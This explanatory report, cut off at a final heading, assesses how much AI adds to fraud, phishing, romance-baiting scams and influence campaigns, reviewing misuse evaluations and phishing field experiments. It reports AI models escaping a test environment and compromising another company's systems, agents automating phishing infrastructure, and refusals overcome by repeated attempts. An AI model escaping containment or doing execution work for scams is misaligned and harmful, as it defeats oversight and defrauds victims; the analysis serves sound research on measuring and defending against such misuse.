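# AI-run fraud, social engineering and influence campaigns: measuring what AI adds and how heavily to weigh the risk

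## What it means for an AI's output to be the attack

In AI-run fraud, social engineering and influence campaigns, an AI system produces some or all of the words, voices or images used to deceive people. Most of these systems are large language models, which write text and hold conversations, but some are tools that clone voices or generate pictures and video. Criminals use them to get money, passwords and confidential data, and governments and political groups use them to shift what the public believes. The tricks are old, but people disagree about how much AI adds to them and how serious that added risk is compared with other AI risks, such as help with biological weapons.

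Social engineering means getting access, data or money by deceiving people instead of breaking software. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it more narrowly, as tricking someone into revealing information such as a password. The wider definition is necessary to cover fraud, because many victims hand over money without revealing anything secret.

The most common form is phishing, in which messages trick people into clicking a link or giving up passwords, data or money. For example, an email that appears to come from a bank warns of a suspicious payment and links to a copy of the bank's login page, which records whatever the customer types. NIST's entry for *phishing* lists eight definitions from different standards, most of which involve a fake, such as a bogus email, a fake website or a false claim to be a trustworthy business. Spear phishing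 is phishing tailored to one recipient. For instance, a diplomat might receive a note that appears to come from the organiser of a conference she is attending, with a "revised programme" attached.

In an impersonation scam, the fraudster poses as a person or institution the victim trusts, often by phone or video. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed review of the research, describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters who used cloned voices or faked video, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative.

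A romance-baiting scam takes longer, because the fraudster builds a relationship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. For example, a text supposedly sent to the wrong number leads to daily conversation, and a month later the new friend recommends a cryptocurrency platform that the fraudsters control. The older name was "pig butchering", the fraudsters' own phrase for fattening a victim before the slaughter. INTERPOL (2024), the international police organisation, asked people to drop it because it shames victims and deters them from coming forward.

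An influence campaign is a coordinated, usually disguised effort to change what a public believes or does. For example, people in one office abroad might run forty accounts that pose as residents of a town and complain about the same candidate for mayor. Such a campaign targets a population and doesn't have to take money from anyone.

AI-run fraud, social engineering and influence campaigns all work mainly through generated language or media aimed at a person. That makes them text-native attacks, a term used loosely to include voice and video.

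### Advice and execution

Assessors call what AI adds to an attacker's powers "uplift". AI provides information uplift when it tells an attacker how to do something, as when a chatbot explains how con artists win trust. It provides execution uplift when it does part of the attack itself, as when a chatbot talks with the victim for three weeks. The person who set that chatbot running may never learn how the con works.

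Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the same distinction in August 2025, when it reported that criminals were using AI to perform sophisticated cyberattacks, "not just advising on how to carry them out". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that AI did the work directly or coordinated it in most of the intrusions it described. One espionage group, which the company links to Russia, had AI workflows that registered web domains, set up the servers for phishing emails, sent the emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found, so they show what is possible but not how common it is.

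### The baseline

Both kinds of uplift are measured against a baseline, which is what the attacker could achieve without the AI system under assessment. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. This definition is sensible, but in a live case nobody observes what the same actor would have done without AI, so an analyst has to estimate it.

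Experiments can do better. A human uplift study gives one randomly chosen group access to AI, withholds it from a control group, and compares how well the two perform a task. The result still depends on what help the control group has. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who run such studies. Some control groups get an ordinary internet search, while others get specialist software or access to human experts. One interviewee noted that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI programming assistant, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to autocomplete.

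What the attacker already has matters a great deal in fraud, which was flourishing before chatbots existed. An established gang already has scripts that work, translators, and staff to type the messages. An AI that writes competent emails adds little to that, but it adds more for a lone beginner with poor English. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes each actor as starting with part of a ladder already built, and treats the AI's contribution as the missing rungs it supplies. On that view, a single figure for a model's "uplift" is not much use until someone names the attacker.

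The baseline also moves. If an assessor compares each new model with the best one that anybody could download the year before, every comparison may show a small step, but five small steps may add up to a large change that no single assessment recorded. An interviewee of Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. A company deciding whether to release a model reasonably asks what that one model adds, but a bank or a police force has to deal with the combined effect of all of them.

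### A pathogen, a network and a person

Biological weapons, computer intrusions and scams differ sharply in how much of the attack remains once the AI has done its part.

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon can get excellent advice and still have to do the laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists barriers that some experts think novices still face: acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. Experiments show the gap between advice and laboratory work. In one study that CSIS cites, a leading model gave non-experts a large information uplift. Their odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet.

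Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, then tested whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt harmless tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus. Half had the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. A later analysis pooling all the tasks found that AI most likely multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

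In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) use "real uplift" only for gains in practical ability, as opposed to knowledge. While they were designing their ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an early version of the AI set-up kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Switching to a different model seemed to fix this, but a person still had to operate the machine.

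A computer intrusion has no such physical stage. It happens entirely on computers, where an AI system can act for itself. But the attacker's commands have to work on the target software, not just look plausible, and the attacker has to get a long series of them right. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), used a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network and a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. An attack chain is such a sequence of steps, from choosing a target to obtaining the money, access or effect sought.

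The same institute commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to find out how far AI helps less skilled people complete one. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues published the results in May 2026 in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Their randomised trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. Participants attempted three complete attack chains, and the uplift in completion was mostly statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could account for the difference. On the easiest chain, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI, so there was little room for a difference to appear.

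Novices' gains were largest on the first questions of each chain. The RAND team calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or perhaps the motivation to keep going. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, a boost across all the tasks. RAND's "execution" uplift still refers to a person doing the attack with a chatbot's help, whereas in execution uplift as defined above, the AI does part of the attack. The AI's safeguards were also on during the study. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts.

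The May trial measured people helped by chatbots, using 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so its result doesn't show that AI acting alone adds little to intrusions. A few months later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tried the same challenges with Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands itself. With prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge, and a human on hand mainly to deal with stuck processes, it solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The targets were passive and had no defender, so this doesn't show that it could break into a well-guarded company. In July 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, an incident that CSIS recounts in detail.

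A scam message has to work on a person, and it succeeds once the recipient believes it and acts. The attacker does not have to keep a biological culture alive or debug an exploit. The message's claims need not be true, a clumsy phrase may do no harm, and the sender can answer any doubts the victim raises. It usually does not matter who falls for the scam, since a fraudster whom one person ignores can write to another. Ordinary users also want language models to write fluent, friendly, well-adapted prose, so the harmful skill is hardly distinct from the useful one.

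Even when an AI's output is the attack, parts of the crime take more than words. Someone still has to receive the money, for instance, and move it before the bank notices. Influence campaigns fit this description less well than scams do. CSIS points out that AI can produce propaganda at scale without supplying the audience that would make it matter. Getting people to read and believe the posts depends on much more than writing them.

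In the biology and intrusion trials, the subjects stood in for attackers, and the researchers observed what they could do. When the AI's output is itself the attack, researchers should instead recruit subjects as the targets and record whether they are deceived.

### More attackers or more attacks

An attack can become more dangerous without becoming more convincing. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish capability uplift from throughput uplift. Capability uplift improves skills, so that more people can mount a sophisticated attack, while throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks. The researchers expect AI to make phishing, one of the seven typical attack chains in their framework, more personalized and less laborious.

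A fraud worker who can keep twenty conversations going at once might manage a hundred if AI drafts the replies (the numbers are invented). The worker would then be deceiving five times as many people with messages no better than before. An experiment that compared the AI's messages with the worker's own would find no difference and might report no uplift. That finding would be correct for capability but would leave out the increase in throughput. In the opposite case, AI adds capability by letting a newcomer hold a conversation in the victim's language that they could not have held without it.

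In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing individuals who ran campaigns against many victims, work that would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. Both judgements concern intrusions, and neither establishes what AI adds to fraud, which never required such rare skill.

A catastrophic-risk assessment is a structured judgement of whether an AI system could contribute to very large-scale harm, such as mass deaths, and what precautions are needed. AI companies make these assessments before releasing their strongest models. They add extra safeguards if a model reaches a set level of ability, or if they cannot show that it falls below that level.

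Deception is hard to place in this scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers scams and manipulation in separate sections and excludes phishing from its section on cyberattacks. Yet in that section's comparison of threats, AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes, while its contribution to the theft of data and passwords appears limited.

The remaining questions are how much execution uplift anyone has observed in fraud, social engineering and influence campaigns, and whether catastrophic-risk assessments give it the right weight. Evidence of large uplift would not settle the second question, because a harm can be common, costly and plainly AI-driven and still fall well short of a catastrophe.

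## Which steps of a scam or influence campaign AI can carry out

To judge how much of an attack an AI system can execute, an assessor first writes out the attack chain and decides where it ends. The end point can greatly change the number of steps. A thief who tricks someone into typing a bank password into a fake login page is nearly done if he only wants to sell the password. If he wants the money in the account, he still has to log in without alarming the bank, add a payee, send a transfer and empty the receiving account before anyone freezes it.

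Published breakdowns of fraud end at different steps. Rodriguez and colleagues list three bottlenecks in phishing: gathering information about the target, creating the malicious attachment or link, and getting it to the target. Their list does not include cashing out. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) starts from what banks see and names seven goals a fraudster may pursue. Two of these are not in the usual lists for computer intrusions. "Positioning" covers what a thief does after getting in, such as changing account settings to prepare a payment, and "monetization" means turning stolen assets into funds the thief can use.

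Assessors can just as easily leave out the start of the chain. Most breakdowns begin with research on the target, but Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, point out that nobody can look for victims on social media without an internet connection, an email address or phone number, and usually an account. Their ten-link chain, which covers both scams and influence campaigns, therefore begins with acquiring and disguising assets, including bank accounts, SIM cards and office buildings. An assessor who leaves out the steps that involve getting accounts and handling money will conclude that AI can do nearly everything.

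### Sorting the steps

Each step then gets one of three labels. A step is "language" if it is carried out through words, voice or images. It is "digital" if it takes other work on a computer, such as registering a web address. It is "people" if it needs a person or institution to cooperate or at least not object, such as a bank that lets a payment through or a police officer who chooses not to intervene.

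The table applies these labels to three attacks. Its romance-baiting entries draw mainly on *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which includes interviews with people from inside the scam industry. The labels are judgements. Where parts of a step would get different labels, the table uses the label for the part most likely to hold an attacker up.

| Step | Credential phishing | Romance-baiting scam | Influence campaign |
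|---|---|---|---|
| Research the target | Collect names, jobs and addresses (digital) | Ask about work, family and savings in early chats (language) | Follow trending topics and online groups (digital) |
| Get accounts, identities and sites | Register a domain and copy a login page (digital) | Buy identities and phone numbers (people); obtain a fake investment site (digital) | Get accounts and phone numbers (people); build websites (digital) |
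| Make the material | Write the email (language) | Write the persona and produce its photos (language) | Write posts and articles, make profile pictures (language) |
| Reach the target | Get past mail filters (digital) | Send opening messages before platforms close the accounts (digital) | Win space in feeds and get real users to share (people) |
| Build trust | Often unnecessary | Chat daily for weeks, with a few short video calls (language) | Keep personas consistent and answer replies (language) |
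| Get the decisive act | Victim enters the password (language); thief uses it (digital) | Senior staff press for larger investments (people) | Audience changes its mind or behaviour (people) |
| Collect the gain | Sell the access, or move money through accounts (people) | Launder the cryptocurrency (people) | Often no money to collect |
| Stay in business | Replace blocked domains (digital) | Keep the police away (people) | Replace deleted accounts (digital) |

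Phishing needs the least human involvement until the money has to be moved. Romance baiting needs people at several points, although conversation takes up most of the working hours. In an influence campaign, the hard part is getting published posts seen. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) covers the production of content and examines whether a pipeline of language models can keep it consistent with little human help. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates a whole campaign, in which operators can publish what they like but the platform's feeds and discovery mechanisms determine which posts become visible.

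Whether AI can carry out a given step can change over time. In 2020 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, ran a fake news site called PeaceData. Nimmo and Hutchins record that it recruited unwitting freelance writers and paid them through PayPal, hired a professional translator, and persuaded an unwitting American to run political advertisements on Facebook. Today a language model could replace the translator and much of the writing, but it could not so easily replace the American, who contributed a real identity in the right country. The freelancers may also have given the site some credibility that generated articles would lack.

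Multiplying the success probabilities of each step can give a badly wrong estimate for the whole attack. The arithmetic is sound if each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, but small errors compound. If ten estimates are each a fifth too low, their product is about nine times too low. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Multiplying phase by phase put the chance of completing one kind of network attack at 0.084, while test evidence on the full chain put it at 0.60. The paper leaves the sevenfold gap as an open question. Nobody has comparable tests of the full chain for scams, so a list of steps is more useful for finding what could stop a scam than for calculating how often it works.

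### Inside the scam compounds

The best evidence on how the work is divided in practice comes from Gressel and colleagues. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting scams, concentrating on the guarded compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal syndicates hold many of their workers by force. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, and for safety took notes instead of recording the interviews. The sample is not random, but a random sample of this industry is probably impossible to draw.

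The paper divides the scam into three stages, which it calls hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers use purchased identities to open accounts and send opening messages. They find out each person's age, job, family background and investment experience, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. In the line stage, they talk to the remaining targets every day for weeks or months, following a playbook and posing as someone attractive and financially comfortable. One survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, a persona chosen because most men would not ask for details.

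The theft happens in the sinker stage. Workers hand the victim to senior staff, who introduce a fraudulent investment platform, display invented gains and often allow a small real withdrawal before pressing for larger sums. When the victim tries to take the money out, the staff invent fees or account freezes to extract more. Of the 145 insider accounts, 127 mentioned such systematic handovers.

In one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, 87% did hook and line work and the other 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technical infrastructure. The researchers reconstructed the division from insiders' accounts, including floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and checked the staffing data with its human-resources personnel. This is careful evidence about one division, but it doesn't support the paper's use of 87% as a figure for scam labour in general. The handovers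 suggest that many compounds split the work similarly, but they don't establish the same percentage.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI in 34 of the interviews. All 34 insiders said they used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, every day, and 30 mentioned reaching it through software that disguises a user's location. Their managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Workers routinely used AI to translate, polish drafts into a particular tone, and draft replies from the chat history. One worker, who spoke no English, preferred ChatGPT to ordinary translation software because it could vary the emotional tone. Workers also routinely used face-swapping on short video calls, which let a whole team share one persona.

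Automation was much less common. Fewer than 35% of the 34 described things like AI-written greetings, shared collections of prompts, or trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. Some insiders knew of bots that sent the greeting before a person took over. None reported a system that built trust from start to finish by itself, or one that ran the entire scam.

Gressel and colleagues give four reasons why a syndicate might automate fully: lower labour costs, more conversations in more languages, less exposure to police raids, and better results with victims. The evidence for better results comes largely from their own seven-day experiment, in which an AI agent won more trust than human partners did. But the insiders also gave a reason not to automate, because trafficked workers still cost less than paying an AI company for the volume of text required. The researchers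 expect full automation anyway, as AI prices fall and governments close compounds. That forecast is reasonable, but the interviews describe workers using an AI assistant.

### When output counts as execution

An AI that writes a scammer's messages can do nearly all the work of one turn in a conversation, but not of the whole scam. A worker who pastes in a victim's message and copies back the AI's reply contributes very little to what the victim reads. However, a persuasive email in a chat window has not been sent to anyone, and the investment platform it recommends may not have been built.

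*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its grading. The AISI team sent fourteen language models a series of requests covering six stages of a romance scam, an impersonation of a chief executive and an identity theft. The stages run from planning to scaling up and don't include laundering. On a six-point scale, answers with ready-to-use material scored four, and those supplying a tool that could carry out tasks scored five or six. Across 20,088 evaluations, 88.5% of answers scored one or two, meaning a refusal or generic information, and only 5.6% scored four or more. Models whose safety training had been deliberately undone scored four or more 22.5% of the time.

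Mai and colleagues conclude that the information the models provided gave relatively little uplift, unless someone worked hard to get round the safeguards. This could be true even if every worker in a scam compound used ChatGPT, because translating a friendly message or making it sound warmer requires no criminal advice, and the request need not look criminal. The tests also covered only text from 2024 and 2025 models, not agents that can open a browser, run programs and send messages.

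Because of such agents, an assessor should now rate the steps marked "digital" differently. The espionage group in Anthropic's report had AI do most of the steps in the phishing column. Rodriguez and colleagues list attempted misuses that include automating logins to a compromised account and copying data out of stolen Gmail accounts, both of which come after the victim has been fooled. Building a fake investment site is ordinary software work, which coding agents often do, but it was never much of an obstacle. One trafficking victim had heard from a team leader that a copied site, including its source code, cost a little over $200.

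AI has made less progress on the "people" steps. An agent can fill in the form to open an account, but it needs a phone number and sometimes an identity that passes a check. It can send cryptocurrency between wallets in seconds, but someone has to exchange the stolen coins for money the gang can spend. Gressel and colleagues report that compound managers reach an arrangement with local authorities on behalf of the companies inside, and software can't do this by itself.

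It is unclear whether AI can carry out extraction. This step is mostly talk, so it could be classed as a language task, and nothing obvious prevents a model from attempting it. Insiders consistently said that syndicates reserve it for their most skilled people because a mistake at that stage wastes weeks of work. But this practice reflects the risks syndicates were willing to take in 2025 or earlier, which is weak evidence of what a model can do. A syndicate running thousands of cheap AI conversations might tolerate more mistakes, since it would have spent less on preparing each victim.

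### What automating most of the work would gain

If AI took over everything that 87% of the workers in a scam division do, the number of victims could stay the same or rise to nearly eight times as many. In a division of 300, 87% is about 261 people, which leaves 39. If those 39 carried on as before, the gang would run the same number of scams with a much smaller workforce. If it could instead retrain all 261 for the remaining work, and that work grew in proportion to the number of victims, it could run at most 300 ÷ 39, or about 7.7, times as many scams.

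Headcount is a poor guide to difficulty. In a study of major computer intrusions, Rodriguez and colleagues instead asked ten security experts at Google to estimate the working days and money needed for each phase of thirteen historical attacks. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. By that measure, three skilled launderers and their fees might account for more of a scam's total than a hundred captive workers. This measure can also mislead, because a step that needs little time or money still stops the attack if nobody can do it.

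A simple example shows why (the numbers are invented). Each month a gang's workers can bring 100 victims to the point of investing. It has enough accounts to support 150 victims, enough senior staff to handle 130, and a launderer who will take the proceeds from 120. It therefore completes 100 scams, and conversation is the bottleneck. Now AI multiplies the conversations by ten. The gang's capacity is the smallest of the four figures:

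min(1,000, 150, 130, 120) = 120

A tenfold increase in the gang's capacity for conversation has produced 20% more victims. If the gang doubles its laundering capacity by finding a second launderer, it can reach 130 victims before its senior staff run out of time. If it then trains more senior staff, it can reach 150 before it runs short of accounts.

The result depends on how much spare capacity the gang had. If its workers could have prepared only 20 victims a month, perhaps because few of them could write Spanish, the same tenfold improvement would have raised completed scams from 20 to 120. To measure what AI adds, an assessor therefore has to find out what limited the gang before and how quickly it can buy more of whatever limits it next.

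Fake accounts seem fairly easy to buy. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of the cost of verifying fake accounts on more than 500 platforms, and Min (2025), in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*, puts the lowest price at 8 cents. The compounds pay more, $70 to $100 each, for identities good enough for a dating or social media profile. Platforms keep closing accounts, so a gang that sends ten times as many messages may need many more accounts.

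Laundering capacity has also grown quickly. According to The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto*, the analytics firm Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, about $44 million a day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Money Launderers Drive Global Ecosystem Worth $82bn* reports that some of their services passed $1 billion within 236 days of starting, and that criminals increasingly prefer them to large exchanges, which can freeze suspect funds. About 10% of the money stolen in romance-baiting scams goes through these networks.

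Gangs can buy fraud tools and laundering services instead of building their own. OCCRP's *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High* describes Huione Guarantee, a Cambodia-based online marketplace, as a "one-stop shop" for both, with an estimated $24 billion in transactions over four years. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports a July 2026 finding by the UN's drugs and crime office that syndicates share financial and operational infrastructure across several kinds of crime. The need to launder money can therefore limit what one gang gains from AI in the short term, but it is a weak reason to expect the whole industry to stay the same size. The limit would be firmer if exchanges and police made laundering services scarce or expensive.

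Automation could also let scam operations work from smaller sites that are harder to find. A compound has to house, feed and guard its workers, which makes it large and easy to find. After raids on the big centres in Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, some operations moved into villas, where the Cambodian authorities find them much harder to police. "They were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped," a UN analyst said in a report carried by B360 Nepal. A gang that needed 39 people instead of 300 would fit in a villa and have less to hide from the police.

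## Testing whether AI messages and conversations deceive people

Replacing a scam worker with a language model helps a gang only if people respond to the model about as well as they did to the worker. Researchers test this by sending people harmless imitations of scam messages and recording how they respond. In one well-known experiment, people clicked on AI-written emails as often as on an email written by human experts. In a much larger one, they clicked on the AI's tailored emails less than half as often as on a human's. Most of the difference between these results comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

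### What a fair test needs

The usual measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a phishing message. A click rate means little on its own because it depends on who the recipients are, what the email offers and whether they were expecting something like it. To find out what AI adds, researchers need a randomly assigned comparison group that receives emails from another source.

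If a company tested AI-written emails on its sales staff and human-written ones on its engineers, the sales staff would probably click more whoever wrote the emails, because they open mail from strangers all day. The difference could then be mistaken for an effect of AI. Random assignment evens out such differences between groups if the groups are large enough, but it can't remove differences between the emails themselves. If the AI's email offers a paid research job and the human's asks for a password reset, the test compares the pretexts as much as the writers.

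What participants know beforehand also affects the results. People who have just been warned about phishing check their emails more carefully, while people who have volunteered to receive test emails may check less carefully because they expect messages from strangers. Researchers can rarely avoid both problems, since the ethical ways to run such a test are to ask for consent or to include it in an employer's existing training.

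Someone who clicks a link may still lose nothing, because they may close the page or type in a password that is useless without a code from their phone. In both main email experiments, the link led to a harmless page, so nobody learned how many people would have gone on to enter a password. How likely a click is to lead to a loss also depends on the email, so one email could easily get more clicks than another but lead to fewer stolen passwords. Following a link to read about a conference is ordinary behaviour at a university, while following a link to reset a password brings a person much closer to giving it away.

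### The 54% experiment

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be tracked. They then used a spreadsheet function to assign the volunteers randomly to four groups.

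The control group got an old spam email about a research workshop, which the researchers had toned down until mail programs stopped blocking it. A second group got an email written by human experts. For a third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile, wrote an email based on it and sent it, all on its own. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the research and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing. The remaining volunteers got emails from the same tool, but two of the researchers could correct the profile or the text first.

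The click rates were 12% for the old spam, 54% for the human experts' messages, 54% for the automated AI's and 56% for those the AI wrote with human help. Each group had about 25 people, so these rates correspond to 3, 13, 14 and 14 people clicking.

The AI's lead over the old spam was 42 percentage points, with a plausible range of roughly 19 to 65, which is too large to be luck. The evidence that AI matched human experts is much weaker. Their click rates were almost identical, but with so few participants the true difference could be as much as 28 points in either direction.

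The human experts also had a different task from the AI. They wrote one email about interdisciplinary research posts, which went to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote to each person separately about that person's own work. So the experiment compared a good mass email, aimed at students and researchers, with individual emails by AI. The two did equally well, which could even count against the AI, since its research into each target brought no extra clicks.

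A formatting mistake complicates the comparison further. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), discloses that in 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended over the rest of the text. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (about 72%), compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended (38%). With so few recipients, the difference may be chance, as Heiding and colleagues point out. But if the mistake did attract clicks, the experts' 54% click rate overstates how well their emails worked, and the AI's emails did better.

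The jump from 12% to 54% is hard to attribute to AI, because the human experts achieved the same jump without it. The control email advertised a workshop that charged a fee, while the published example of an AI email offered a research collaboration, which would probably do better with students and researchers whoever wrote it.

It is uncertain how far the rates apply to people outside the experiment. The volunteers were expecting emails based on information they had supplied, which may have made them more likely to click. But Heiding and colleagues found that only 60 of the 101 volunteers claimed their reward within a week or clicked the link. Some of the others may never have opened the email, which would have lowered the click rate in every group.

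*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 56 studies, cites industry reports for click rates of up to 54% in AI-enabled phishing operations, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Those figures almost certainly come from the experiment described above, where the 12% was three people who clicked on one toned-down spam email.

### A larger test, in which the human writer won

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran their test on 7,741 staff of TU Braunschweig, a German university. They built it into the university's compulsory phishing training, which the staff's elected personnel council had approved. A week before the first email, everyone received a briefing with links to training material and an instruction to delete anything suspicious. The emails went out over two weeks.

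The researchers searched the web for each address and found public information on 4,010 people, of whom 3,310 received AI-written spear phishing emails. The system read the first five search results for each address, wrote a profile, chose a suitable fictitious sender (such as someone from an academic conference), and wrote an email. It used small, freely available models that an attacker could run on private computers.

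A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote individually to another 100 people, spending five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the email. Everyone else got a generic email, either a human-written password-reset message for the university's file-sharing service or an AI-written invitation to a survey about communication at the university.

The AI's spear phishing emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 24.2% for the human's. Generic emails had much lower click rates, at 3.7% for the AI's and 4.1% for the human's. The human's spear phishing rate is based on only 99 delivered emails, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate.

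AI matched human writers in one experiment and lost badly in the other largely because the human writers had different tasks in the two experiments. In Braunschweig, the human, like the AI, read about one person and then wrote to that person, choosing from the same fictitious senders. Heiding's experts wrote one message for everybody.

The AI systems differed just as much. Heiding and colleagues used leading commercial models of 2024, and their tool started from the field each volunteer had named and kept searching until it had enough material. Czybik and colleagues wanted to model an attacker who avoids commercial services to stay secret, so they used much weaker models and stopped at five web pages. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it wrote better profiles than their own system had.

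One experiment therefore compared a strong AI with a lightly tailored human email, and the other compared a weak AI with carefully tailored ones. Neither compared a strong AI with carefully tailored human emails, which is the comparison an assessor would most like to see. Both also used models far behind those of late 2026. Czybik and colleagues have no good reason to treat their human writer's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models might achieve, because seven minutes' work by one researcher is not the limit of what a person can write, let alone a machine.

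Overall click rates also differed, most likely because of what people had been told. Volunteers awaiting tailored emails clicked more than half the time, while staff on the lookout for phishing clicked about a tenth of the time. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when they hadn't been warned, and conclude that their own click rates are lower bounds.

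That is reasonable for the rates, but not for the ratio between them. The password-reset email closely resembled messages from the university's own training campaigns in 2024, which had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. If training had taught staff to spot that kind of email, it would have lowered the generic rate more than the personalised one. Personalisation would then look more effective in Braunschweig than it would among untrained people.

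The AI's emails drew more clicks in total, 330 compared with 24 for the human's, because it could write to thousands of people. This is throughput uplift without capability uplift, and its value to an attacker depends on the cost of each email.

### Whether personalisation "almost triples" the click rate

Czybik and colleagues report as their main result that AI spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. Their data support a smaller increase, because the two groups of recipients differed.

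Everyone who got a spear-phishing email had a public profile, because the AI needed information to write about. But 85% of the generic emails that arrived went to people without one, who click less on the same generic emails than people with profiles do, possibly because some of them hardly use their university accounts. Whatever the reason, part of the gap between the 10% and 4% click rates comes from differences in who received the emails.

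The researchers had also picked 600 people with public profiles at random to receive the generic emails, which allows a fair comparison using the full breakdown in the paper's appendix. The table divides clicks by delivered emails throughout and combines the results for the two generic emails.

| Recipients | AI spear phishing | Generic emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short public profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 |
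| Medium public profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 |
| Long public profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 |
| All with a public profile | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) | 1.8 |
| No public profile | none sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) | – |

Among people with public profiles, AI spear phishing got about 1.8 times as many clicks per email as generic phishing. The generic emails got only 32 clicks, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5.

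The table also corrects a smaller error, which made the headline result look weaker. The AI's published click rate of 10.0% is based on emails sent, while the other three main rates are based on emails delivered. Using emails delivered raises the AI's rate to 10.4%.

Czybik and colleagues also give a more exact ratio, 2.74. It matches the combined rate for the AI's and the human's spear phishing, 10.8%, divided by the 3.9% rate for all generic emails. If they calculated it that way, the figure overstates the AI's own performance for a second reason, because it includes the human's far more successful spear phishing.

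A ratio of 1.8 would still interest any attacker, but it mainly measures the effect of personalisation, not of AI. When AI and a human each wrote a generic email, there was no clear difference between the two. Subject matter also affects the ratio, because the AI's personalised emails were mostly about topics such as conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about passwords and a survey. When the personalised emails are compared only with the AI-written survey invitation, the ratio for people with public profiles falls to about 1.5, which could be due to chance.

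### Why longer profiles brought fewer clicks

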